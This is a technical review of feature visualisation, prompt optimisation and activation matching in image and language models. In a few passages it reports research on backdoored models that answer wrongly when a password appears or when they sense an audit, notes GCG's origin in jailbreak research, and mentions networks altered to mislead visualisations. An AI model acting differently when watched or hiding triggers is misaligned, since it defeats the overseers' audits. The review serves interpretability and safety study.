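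Bladon and Bent's main figure shows the problem on a small scale. It displays all 35 images, except that they replaced one of the five for the face area with the clearest face their procedure had produced. They disclose the swap, but it weakens their comparison between the highest-scoring image and the most face-like one, because the most face-like image was chosen from more than five candidates. The other four images are better evidence, because they also appeared to contain facial features and nobody had selected them for their looks. However, the people who judged them knew the target. Bladon and Bent could instead have asked raters who did not know the target to match each image to one of the seven regions, with a one-in-seven chance of guessing correctly.

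Bladon and Bent were more cautious about the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings. The images from its five restarts agreed more closely than those for any other region, but were no easier to interpret. All five showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to call architecture.

Choosing an image by score is no safer than choosing by inspection. The face-area search reached a predicted activity of 0.343 in colour and 0.339 in greyscale, but the colour image had a layer of fine texture over the face. A researcher choosing by score would have picked the image with the texture. Inspection is a reasonable way to choose an illustration, but when the images are used as evidence about the model, it is better to publish every restart with its score.

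### Diversity terms

Restarts may produce varied images only by chance, whereas a diversity term makes the search produce several images at once and rewards them for being different. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit for which a plain search gave an image with eyes and downward curves, suggesting that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With a diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. A diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, so researchers need to check the extra images against photographs.

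Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, studied the price of diversity in activation. They searched for a batch of images x₁, …, xₙ that maximises

Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here P measures how natural an image is according to a separate model of photographs, and d is the distance between two images in the activations of the preceding layer. The number λ sets how much diversity counts. The formula uses the smallest distance between any two images because the average can be large even when some images are duplicates. For example, if four images lie on a circle, two at one point and two at the opposite point, the average angle between pairs is 120 degrees, the same as when all four are evenly spaced. The smallest angle is 0 degrees in the first case and 90 in the second.

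They first tested the method on a model of a complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the light and dark bars fall. In this model, one position of the bars gave the highest activation, but every position gave more than 80 per cent of it. Without the diversity term, four of six searches ended at the best image. Someone who relied on these searches would probably have concluded that the cell responds only to bars in one position, and missed its most important property, that it responds to them in any position. With λ set to 2, the images spread evenly over all the positions.

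Cadena and colleagues raised λ for each unit in VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier, as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum. In one layer of 256 units, this increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold for some units. A network with the same structure but random weights tolerated much less variation between images, so VGG-19 had acquired this tolerance in training.

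They chose the 90 per cent threshold by judging the images by eye, and this choice affects which patterns appear. On the two-pattern unit from the first section, max(u·x, 0.9 v·x), the pair u and v averages 0.95 and passes. If the factor were 0.7, the pair would average 0.85 and fail, although the unit would still respond to v. An average can also hide a weak image, since five images at full activation and one at 40 per cent average exactly 90 per cent.

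In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) explored the trade-off directly. They started from a strongly activating image found with XDream and searched for images as far from it as possible that kept the unit's activation close to its original value. They tested 77 output units of a ResNet50 network trained to resist adversarial examples, with ten seeds per unit. When they measured distance in pixels, activation fell by 34 per cent on average. They call this drop minor, but it is much larger than Cadena and colleagues allowed, so the images represent a broader and weaker response.

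A diversity search reveals only the kinds of variety that its distance measure rewards. Measuring distance in pixels mostly produced changes in brightness and contrast, measuring it in a middle layer changed texture, and measuring it in a late layer changed pose. These searches also stay fairly close to the top of a unit's activation range. A later section discusses searches for moderate activation levels.

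### The case against the objective

All these remedies assume that a strongly activating image is worth finding. One reason to doubt this is that optimised images score higher than the natural images they are supposed to resemble. Bladon and Bent's photograph of a face gave a predicted activity of 0.080 in the face area, while their optimised image gave 0.339. For one output unit of CaffeNet, Xiao and Kreiman reached an activation of 72.42, while the highest from more than 1.4 million photographs was 40.55. If the aim is to find a typical example of what excites the unit, the problem is the objective, because a stronger search would only move further from the photographs.

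The aim may be different, though. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation is useful because it separates what causes an activation from what accompanies the cause in photographs. An exaggerated image can still separate the two.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran the frequency-space search on the class outputs of several networks and then had each network classify the resulting images. ResNet50 assigned them to the intended class only 21.3 per cent of the time, and a vision transformer only 17.0 per cent. One explanation, from Nguyen and colleagues, is that an image that excites the unit for the hartebeest, an antelope, may excite the unit for the similar-looking impala even more, and the usual objective does nothing to prevent this. But a search that stopped at a low activation would also produce misclassified images, so these percentages do not show whether the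 objective or the search caused the errors.

Görgün and colleagues instead optimised images so that their activations, across several layers, had the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class. The two networks then recognised 99.9 and 89.6 per cent of the images, and participants in a 58-person study also found them easier to interpret. However, because the method matches images to photographs, it is less suited to finding out what else a network responds to. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the related point that an image may have to depart from natural ones to reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

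In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes optimised images the way it processes photographs. They used images optimised for the class outputs of Inception-V1 and compared their activations in every layer with those of photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity scores so that 1 matched the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 matched that between photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The test covers one older network and one visualisation method. It also cannot show whether a bad optimum or a bad objective caused the low scores, because it examines only the images that the search returned.

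Geirhos and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which assumes that the search has succeeded and the researcher knows a unit's exact maximum and minimum and the inputs that produce them. Without further knowledge, the safest prediction of the unit's activation on a new input is halfway between the two extremes, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no other rule offers a better guarantee. Whatever rule the researcher uses, for any unit there is another with the same extremes on which the rule errs by at least half the range. The researcher cannot even be sure whether the activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

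Two units can respond differently to the same input yet have identical visualisations, even if both are linear. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

This example depends on limiting each input separately. If the input vector must instead have a fixed length, as in the formulation of Erhan and colleagues, the two units have different best inputs. Non-linear units are still ambiguous under this constraint. For example, the two-pattern unit has the same best input and maximum whether its second factor is 0.9 or 0.3.

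The theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible unit, but they do not show how often trained networks contain units that would mislead a researcher. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. For example, Carloni's optimised images for "hammer" contained hands and those for "llama" contained fences, which suggests that the classifier may use these cues. Photographs without hands or fences could test this. Caution is also warranted because someone who controls a network can alter it so that searches from the usual starting points give misleading images, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

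In 2021, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, tested whether the images help people in practice, using units from nine layers of Inception-V1. Each participant saw nine reference images for a unit and then two copies of a photograph that strongly excited it. A grey or coloured square covered a different part of each copy, in one where it reduced the activation most and in the other where it reduced it least. The participant had to say which copy excited the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

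The references were optimised images, strongly activating photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A control group saw no references. The two experts in the table were the study's first two authors.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
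| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Zimmermann and colleagues' overall figure for optimised images is 68 per cent. The images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs, which require no optimisation. A lack of variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the nine optimised images for each unit came from a search for diverse results. The task did favour photographs in one respect. It tested participants only on photographs, so an optimised image gained no advantage by revealing a response to something outside the dataset. The study also predates methods such as VITAL. Participants in VITAL's study judged how well images matched a class or a set of photographs, or described what they saw, so we don't yet know whether clearer images would help people to predict a unit's activation.

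## Feature visualisation in language models

Feature visualisation in a language model searches over prompts instead of images. The usual alternative is to run the model on a large collection of text and keep the passages with the highest activations. A search can find prompts that aren't in the collection, and it takes less compute when a researcher wants to study only a few latents. But prompts are harder to optimise than images, and repeated searches for the same latent often end at very different activations.

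### Why text is harder

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a table. The rest of the network works on these numbers, so researchers can calculate the gradient of an activation with respect to them. But following that gradient moves an embedding to a point between tokens, which corresponds to no text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that replacing an optimised embedding with the nearest real token can leave a low activation. Most methods therefore swap whole tokens.

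There are too many swaps to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, a prompt of ten tokens has about a million variants that differ in one token. The gradient provides a shortcut. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing the token there, whose embedding is e, with a token whose embedding is e′ changes the activation by approximately

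g·(e′ − e)

One gradient calculation gives g for every position, and hence an estimate for every possible swap.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a swap can be a large one. Suppose that prompts have two tokens, that each token's embedding is a single number, either 0 or 1, and that the activation is

f(a, b) = 11 − 10(a − b)² − (a + b − 2)²

The prompt (0, 0) scores 7, (1, 1) scores 11, and the two mixed prompts score 0. At (0, 0) the slope is 4 for each token, so the estimated activation after either swap is 11, but the actual activation is 0. No single swap improves on (0, 0), so it is a local optimum for a search that changes one token at a time, and the search gets stuck there. If a and b could take any value, f would have only one peak, and ordinary gradient ascent would climb from (0, 0) straight to (1, 1). The search gets stuck only because it has to use whole tokens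 and change them one at a time.

Thompson and colleagues describe a realistic version of this problem, in which an important word consists of two tokens. Swapping only one token makes the text much less natural and may not raise the activation, but swapping both could improve the prompt in both respects.

### Greedy, beam and evolutionary search

Greedy coordinate search, often called GCG, comes from research on prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from a random prompt and repeats four steps:

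1. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap.
2. Shortlist the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Create a batch of candidates by making random swaps from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the highest activation.

The search uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps, then chooses among them by measured activation. It can still stall at a prompt that a single swap would improve, because that swap may be missing from the shortlist or from the batch.

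Beam search needs no gradient. It keeps a set of promising prompts, extends each with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and keeps the best of the extended prompts. Cardoso and colleagues point out a weakness when the search measures the activation at the last token. For a latent that fires only on the word "foo", the search would tend to produce "foo foo foo". A better prompt might have a single "foo" after well-chosen words, but the search can't go back and change the earlier tokens.

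Thompson and colleagues developed evolutionary prompt optimisation, or EPO, specifically for interpretability. It extends greedy coordinate search by rewarding fluent text. For a prompt t, it maximises

f(t) − λ C(t)

where C(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the prompt's tokens, and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the preceding ones. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. Since the best λ differs between units, EPO keeps several prompts at once and selects each with a different λ. The researcher then has a range of prompts to inspect, from fluent ones with modest activations to garbled ones with high activations.

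Thompson and colleagues found that both EPO and greedy coordinate search often got stuck, so every 30 steps they discarded all but one prompt and rebuilt the set from it. This is weaker than a true restart because the search continues from a prompt it has already found.

They also ran EPO 60 times from random prompts on one neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Many kinds of prompt could raise the neuron's activation to 5, but almost only phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example" and "i.e.", raised it further. A researcher whose only run ended at 2.4 could therefore have described the neuron wrongly. The successful runs also found misspellings such as "exmaple", which a researcher might otherwise have to search a lot of text to find.

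*ContextBench* tested variants of EPO that change several tokens at once to try to escape local optima. One variant periodically asked GPT-4o to write new prompts based on the best ones so far. Another kept the tokens that contributed most to the activation and had a second model rewrite most of the others. The second variant beat ordinary EPO on 60 per cent of latents and lost on 37 per cent, so changing several tokens at once helped only moderately.

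Some searches fail because they receive no useful signal. *ContextBench* includes models trained to answer questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt. EPO recovered one-token passwords in 5.1 per cent of cases and never recovered a password of two or three tokens. This is probably because a partly correct password has no effect, so the search gets no signal that it is getting closer. In a related test, a model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO again failed to find the trigger. EPO succeeded in nearly all cases once the experimenters changed the target from the model's wrong answers to an internal direction that detected the trigger. They needed examples of the trigger to find this direction, so the method would not work for an unknown trigger.

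### How ADAPT works

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT after seeing how strongly greedy coordinate search depended on its starting prompt. ADAPT first runs a beam search in three separate groups, starting from 5,000 single tokens. The search adds likely tokens to the end of a prompt or inserts them in the middle, which avoids the "foo foo foo" problem. It then passes on the best prompts from any stage, so these can differ in length.

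The main search runs for 25 steps on a set of about ten prompts. At each step, ADAPT chooses at random between two ways of creating candidates. One uses gradient estimates, as in greedy coordinate search. The other ignores the gradient and draws replacement tokens from the language model's predictions, so it can find improvements that the gradient estimates would have ranked too low.

ADAPT keeps the groups separate throughout the search, because minor variations of one good prompt could soon fill every place if all candidates competed with each other. It reserves two places for each group's best prompts. It gives the remaining places to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, and limits how many any group can take. This lets the search continue exploring different parts of the space, including through groups with weaker prompts.

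ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, which starts low and increases during the search:

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

Here t is the step number, t_mid is the step where the penalty rises fastest, and s controls how suddenly it rises. The search can therefore look for high activations first and improve the wording later.

### ADAPT compared with earlier methods

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT and the three earlier methods on their 486 latents, which came from layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of methods, the table shows which one reached the higher activation more often, and on what share of the latents.

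| More successful method | Compared with | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Beam search | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | Greedy coordinate search | 70.4% |
| Greedy coordinate search | EPO | 63.2% |
| Greedy coordinate search | Beam search | 56.4% |
| Beam search | EPO | 50.2% |

On at least 70.4 per cent of latents, greedy coordinate search missed a prompt that ADAPT found, which proves that its results there were not optimal. ADAPT fell short on the other 29.6 per cent. These percentages do not measure how large the gaps were. They also cannot be used to identify which part of ADAPT was responsible, because its start, mixture of swaps and groups all differ from those of greedy coordinate search.

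Greedy coordinate search did better than beam search in the early layers but weakened in later ones, and beam search did slightly better in the last layers. ADAPT's results were more even across layers. All four methods were tested on the same latents, so the change in the methods' ranking must come from the searches. One possible reason is that the gradient estimate becomes less accurate in later layers, which depend on the embeddings through more non-linear steps. This would not affect beam search, which does not use the gradient, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Using only greedy coordinate search could make latents in later layers seem less responsive to text than they are.

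Cardoso and colleagues divided each activation by the dataset maximum, which is only a lower bound on the true maximum. In *ContextBench*, EPO's fluent prompts beat the strongest examples from a text collection on about 95 per cent of latents, with activations averaging about three times the recorded maximum. This average is rough, because a few examples from the collection also scored far above the recorded maximum, which should have covered them. Still, a ratio of 1 clearly does not mean that a search has found the best prompt. If a search reaches 1.2 times the dataset maximum on two latents whose true maxima are 1.3 and 4 times the dataset's, it is close to the true maximum for the first latent but far below it for the second.

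Optimised prompts can also produce lower activations than the best passages in a dataset. Thompson and colleagues used EPO to maximise activation along random directions in Pythia-12B and compared the results with the best passages from 100 million tokens of text. EPO reached higher activations when they counted all its prompts, but the text passages tended to score slightly higher when they counted only its reasonably fluent prompts.

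The ranking of the methods depends on how researchers set them up. EPO lost to greedy coordinate search on 63.2 per cent of latents in the ADAPT experiments, but beat it on 92.4 per cent in *ContextBench*. One reason is that *ContextBench* compared only reasonably fluent prompts, and greedy coordinate search produced few of these. This is only part of the explanation, since EPO also had a higher average without the fluency limit. Another reason is that the teams divided their computation differently. In the ADAPT experiments, Cardoso and colleagues ran greedy coordinate search on six independent prompts and kept the best, while EPO selected its six from a shared pool, which tended to fill with variations of one prompt. *ContextBench* gave EPO a pool of eight and greedy coordinate search only one prompt at a time.

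### Local optima, noisy gradients and short runs

To find out why greedy coordinate search fails, Cardoso and colleagues first tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of a swap. They took prompts from earlier runs on 50 latents and made 64 new swaps from the gradient's shortlist and 64 from the language model's predictions. They then recorded the gradient rank of each swap that raised the activation.

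Within the shortlist, low-ranked swaps led to improvements almost as often as high-ranked ones, though the largest improvements were more common near the top. Many of the helpful swaps suggested by the model's predictions had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient is therefore useful but noisy, and a shortlist based on it can exclude helpful swaps. Some searches may stall for this reason before reaching a local optimum.

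The next test measured how much the results varied between runs on the set of 50 harder latents from the last three layers. Cardoso and colleagues used two of the six starting prompts from the main experiment, one written by a language model, which had the highest average final activation, and one made of random tokens, which had the lowest. They ran the search three times from each prompt on every latent.

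The median spread between the highest and lowest of three runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. The runs differed only in their random choices of swaps, so the starting point cannot explain the spread. A search of this kind has no sharp basins, since one start can lead to several results with different probabilities. The spread would probably be larger with more runs and smaller for latents that are easier to optimise.

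The model-written start led to a higher best activation than the random start in 62 per cent of configurations, a modest advantage. If there was one comparison per latent, that is 31 out of 50, and two equally good starts would produce a result at least that favourable to the model-written one about 6 per cent of the time. The test used only one prompt of each kind, so it cannot show whether model-written prompts are better in general.

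Planted targets, for which a good solution is already known, give stronger evidence that a good start helps, though for a different objective. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) took 100 ordinary prompts, recorded a language model's answers to each and searched for another prompt that would make the same answers likely. Greedy coordinate search did better on 90 per cent of the prompts when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original than from arbitrary tokens. GPT-4's guesses alone were only about as good as the results of searching from arbitrary tokens, so the improvement came from combining a good start with further search. Even then, the search never found a prompt that scored as well as the original.

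Cardoso and colleagues attribute the variation in their results to local optima, but their runs were also short. Greedy coordinate search had 50 steps, each with 32 candidates. Even if each of the six prompts had its own 32, this comes to 9,600 candidates per latent. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used 700 steps and about 490,700 runs of the model to recover a prompt from a model's output with the same method. Feature visualisation needs a search that takes less compute because every latent requires its own, but some of the 0.20 spread may come from runs that would have kept improving.

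Some evidence suggests that longer runs would not have helped much. Thompson and colleagues report that greedy coordinate search methods can get stuck very quickly, and *ContextBench* found no benefit from running EPO for more than 50 steps on the hidden triggers. However, neither result concerns the latents in ADAPT's test. The simplest check would be to run the same searches for several times as long and see whether the spread shrinks.

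### Fluency penalties and readable prompts

A fluency penalty might help a search as well as make its results easier to read. If many poor local optima are garbled text, penalising such text could steer the search past them. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on the 50 harder latents by adding a penalty to greedy coordinate search, with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher values led to lower activations across the whole set, so they found no sign that the penalty helped the search.

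This result is evidence that the penalty doesn't help the search reach higher activations, but it doesn't show how the penalty affects local optima. The penalty also changes the objective, so even a perfect search might give up some activation for fluency when λ is large. A sharper test would remove the penalty halfway through and check whether the search then reached a higher activation than one that never had it. ADAPT does something closer to the reverse, starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it later. Melamed and colleagues also found that a penalty did not help. When searches started from GPT-4's guesses, the search without a penalty came closer to the original prompt's behaviour in 70 per cent of comparisons.

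Cardoso and colleagues then tested whether prompts with higher activations are easier to understand. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For greedy coordinate search, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645. Prompts with activations above the dataset maximum were nearly always understandable, even without a fluency penalty, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. Adding a fluency penalty with λ = 1 did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored higher than those from greedy coordinate search.

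A correlation of 0.645 means that activation accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in ratings, so many prompts are much clearer or more obscure than their activation suggests. The choice of latents may have raised the correlation, because the researchers added ten with activations above the dataset maximum to a set of mostly difficult ones. The raters also saw an explanation of each latent and its strongest dataset examples. Their ratings therefore measure how well a prompt fits a known pattern, and a prompt that revealed an unexpected pattern could have received a low rating.

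For other objectives, a prompt can score well without being readable. In Melamed and colleagues' experiment, one original prompt asked for a description of how stars form. GPT-4's guess at that prompt was a clear question about the creation of new stars, but the answers it produced differed from the original's by 16.3 on a measure where 0 means identical behaviour. A garbled prompt from the search differed by only 4.4. Activation and readability go together more often for latents, perhaps because a latent may depend on a narrow pattern that has to appear in the text, whereas a prompt can reproduce a model's answers in many ways.

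### Continuous embeddings

According to a conjecture posted on a research forum, the search has almost no local minima if embeddings can take any values, because a prompt's embeddings contain so many adjustable numbers that gradient descent can always find a way to improve. The best solutions would then form a large connected region that a search could reach from any starting point.

The experiments behind the conjecture used ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in missing words. In one case, the search adjusted the embeddings of "The animal that says bark is a ____" until the model's predictions nearly matched those for the same sentence with "neigh" in place of "bark". Searches on 64 examples and searches from random embeddings also brought the mismatch close to zero. A similar test on Llama-3.2-1B, a small text-generating model, also succeeded from random embeddings, usually in fewer than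 1,000 steps.

But the solutions were not useful as text. The search changed the prediction from a dog to a horse by moving the embedding of "bark" about 0.8 units. Since "neigh" was about 2.5 units away, the nearest token was still "bark". In Llama, the nearest tokens changed, but to nonsense.

These experiments suggest that gradient descent rarely gets stuck when it can adjust every embedding freely and only has to reproduce a model's predictions for one missing word. They did not test whether the solutions form a connected region, nor did they maximise a latent. Cardoso and colleagues searched over real tokens for the highest activation of a latent. The two sets of results are compatible, since the function f above has a single peak for continuous values but still traps a search that swaps one token at a time.

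The conjecture also seems to fail for some continuous searches. When the target is a whole activation vector, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) reports many local minima far from the true prompt, and Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, found that extra steps did not help with the tokens their search got wrong.

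## Activation matching

Activation matching searches for an input that reproduces a given activation vector. Even a perfect match can mislead, because many inputs may produce the same vector and the search returns only one.

### Metamers

Two different inputs are metamers if they produce the same activations. The term comes from research on human perception, where it describes physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. Researchers generate metamers for a network to find out which differences between inputs do not affect its activations.

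A small example shows how much the search contributes to the result. Suppose an image has two pixels and a layer has one unit that adds them. A photograph with pixels (0.9, 0.1) gives an activation of 1, as does every other image with x₁ + x₂ = 1. The matching loss is (x₁ + x₂ − 1)², which is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck. But the slope is the same for both pixels, so each step changes them equally and preserves their initial difference.

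| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Start at (0.2, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Start at (0.8, 0.1) | (0.85, 0.15) |
| Any start, with a penalty on differences between pixels | (0.5, 0.5) |

All three results match the photograph's activation perfectly. The first is brighter on the right, although the photograph is brighter on the left. The second looks much like the photograph, and the third is a uniform grey. The starting point and the penalty determine which result the researcher sees.

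The same thing happens in any linear layer a(x) = Wx. The gradient of the matching loss is 2Wᵀ(Wx − t), a combination of the rows of W, so the search never changes the part of the starting image that W maps to zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a layer computed 1,000 weighted sums of them, the search would leave at least 149,528 dimensions of the starting image unchanged. Real layers are not linear, but this suggests one reason why an image that matches a late layer may still look like the noise the search started from.

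### Searching from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks that recognise objects or spoken words, and tested whether people could recognise them too. For images, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on a photograph and recorded the activations A at one stage, meaning a layer or block of layers.
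2. They started a new image from white noise around mid-grey, so that the start would not favour any kind of object.
3. They adjusted the image by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ is the new image's activation vector. This ratio expresses the error as a fraction of the size of the original activations.
4. They ran the search for 24,000 steps and halved the maximum step size every 3,000.

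At the stage being matched, the noise left many rectifiers at zero, where the gradient vanishes, as it does for negative x in the first section's loss, (max(0, x) − 1)². Feather and colleagues solved this by treating the slope of these rectifiers as 1 everywhere. At x = −1, the substitute slope of the loss is 2(0 − 1) × 1 = −2 instead of 0, so the search moves right and can reach the solution at x = 1. The substitution affects only the path of the search, because the activations they compared at the end were the network's real ones.

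### When a match counts as successful

Feather and colleagues wanted to conclude that if an image produces the same activations as a photograph of a dog, but people cannot see a dog in it, then the network ignores differences that matter to people. This argument depends on the activations really being the same. A search that failed completely would return its starting noise, and people would not see a dog in that either. If searches failed more often at later stages, people would recognise fewer of the images from those stages, even if the network ignored exactly what people ignore.

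Each metamer therefore had to pass two tests. For the first, Feather and colleagues measured how similar its activations were to those of the photograph and compared this with the similarity between randomly chosen images, using a million random pairs. The metamer had to fall outside the range of the random pairs on each of three measures: two kinds of correlation, and the signal-to-noise ratio

10 log₁₀(Σx² / Σ(x − y)²)

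where x stands for the photograph's activations and y for the metamer's. Correlations alone would not be enough because they ignore overall scale. If every activation were half as large as it should be, both correlations would be perfect, but the signal-to-noise ratio would be only 6 decibels. An error of 1 per cent corresponds to 40 decibels.

For the second test, the network had to assign the metamer to the same class as the photograph. This guards against small errors that have large effects. An exact match at one stage guarantees a match at all later stages, because they receive the same input, but an approximate match can leave a small error in the direction that later layers use to tell dogs from cats.

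The first test is fairly lenient on its own, because two random photographs usually have little in common, so even a loose match could score higher than every random pair. But the correlations were generally close to 1. The quality of the match also did not predict whether people recognised a metamer, so poor matches probably did not produce the result.

### What people recognised

Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs and were easy to recognise. Recognition fell from stage to stage, and by the last stages it was near chance for standard networks. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten standard vision networks, in networks trained without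 labels, and in two speech networks, where listeners had to identify a word.

A single unrecognisable metamer that passes both tests, however the search found it, is strong evidence that the network ignores something that people do not.

The percentage of metamers that people recognise is harder to interpret. The original photograph is always one input that produces the matching activations, and people can recognise it. The percentage therefore depends on which of the many matching inputs the search tends to find, as well as on the network. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample these inputs evenly. They point out that this cannot explain away the mismatch with human perception, but could affect comparisons between networks.

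In one such comparison, adversarially trained networks had much more recognisable metamers than standard ones, though late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The training may have changed what the networks ignore. It may also have changed their gradients so that searches ended at more natural-looking matches. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect the second effect, but they could not rule it out. Other networks tended to recognise the same metamers as people did, but this does not settle the question, because any bias in the search would affect both results. A more direct check would be to repeat the searches from several kinds of starting image, including photographs of other objects, and see whether the ranking of the networks changes.

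Feather and colleagues tested Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty on unnatural images by using it to generate metamers for AlexNet, an early image classifier. People recognised these metamers more often than those generated without the penalty, but less often than those from an adversarially trained network. The penalty therefore reduced the mismatch without removing it.

The penalty also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest version, only 2 of 400 metamers for the first rectifier stage passed the tests, so Feather and colleagues used weaker penalties for early stages. Without the tests, a researcher could have shown people 400 smooth images and drawn conclusions about the layer, even though almost none of the images reproduced its activations. Feather and colleagues also object to penalties in principle, because a penalty adds information about natural images that the network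 may not contain.

### Matching several networks at once

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for images that match a photograph's activations in several networks at once. They reasoned that each network ignores some differences between images because of its own quirks, and that matching several networks would remove the effect of these quirks. The search rotated through the networks, taking ten steps on each at a time, for a total of 40,000 steps.

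In the two-pixel example, a second network that computes x₁ + 2x₂ would give the photograph an activation of 1.1. The photograph, (0.9, 0.1), is then the only image that produces the target activations in both networks. Adding networks narrows the set of solutions, so the starting noise has less influence on the result.

Lukas and colleagues matched activations at stages about 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the way through each network. They measured how often about 25 other networks, rather than people, assigned a metamer to the right class, and applied several measures of image quality. A group of four convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even at the late stage, but a single convolutional network and a group of four transformers did not. Four adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

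The improvement with convolutional networks may occur because four networks together retain more information about the photograph than one does. This cannot be the full explanation, because four standard transformers did not produce the same benefit. Even when the group search produces recognisable images, each network may still give an unrecognisable image the same activations as the photograph. The group search avoids that image only because another network responds to it differently.

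Some of the searches may also have stopped before reaching a good match. Early layers discard little, so a close match there should nearly reproduce the photograph and be the easiest to classify. But the classifying networks averaged 48 per cent accuracy on early-stage metamers, compared with 55 per cent on middle-stage and 42 per cent on late-stage ones. The matches may instead have been good but contained slight noise that misled the classifiers. Lukas and colleagues say this can happen with images that people still find clear.

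### Prompts that imitate a steering vector

Researchers can use activation matching to test whether a prompt can have the same effect on a language model as a steering vector. Steering vectors are easy to apply for anyone who can edit a model's activations, but most users can only type text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a 2026 bachelor's thesis by Batuhan Akar at ETH Zürich, tested this with a vector that makes a model answer English questions in German.

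Akar built the vector by averaging a model's activations on German examples and subtracting the average for the English versions. He did this separately at four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B). He then matched activations at the formatting tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's text and the model's answer. These tokens are the same for every question.

For each question, he ran the model without any added text, added the vectors at these positions with a strength of 2, and recorded the resulting activations t. He then used greedy coordinate search to find 20 tokens that, when placed after the question, minimise

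L(s) = Σ ‖a(q, s) − t‖²

Here q is the question, s is the 20-token suffix, and the sum runs over the four layers and all the formatting positions. The search started from a row of x's and ran for 250 steps.

Akar produced t by editing the model, so unlike a planted target, it may have no suffix that reproduces it. He therefore measured behaviour as well. When he added the vectors directly to Gemma 2 2B, the model answered 27 of 30 test questions in German. With the matched suffixes, it answered 26. A difference of one question is too small to mean anything, so the suffixes worked about as well as the vectors in this test.

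The choice of objective made a large difference. Akar also ran the same search to make the model begin its answer with a fixed German sentence. This succeeded on only 36.7 per cent of questions with Gemma 2 2B. With Qwen3 1.7B it succeeded on 83.3 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for activation matching. He tried only one German sentence, and another might have worked better. A version that matched the angle between the activations and the vector, instead of the full target, reached 53.3 per cent on Gemma.

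### Closer matches with continuous suffixes

To see how much the restriction to real tokens limited the optimisation, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with 20 embeddings that could take any values. These continuous suffixes reached lower losses than any suffix made of tokens. The table shows how often each model answered in German.

| Model and steering strength | Tokens | Continuous embeddings |
|---|---|---|
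| Gemma 2 2B, strength 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

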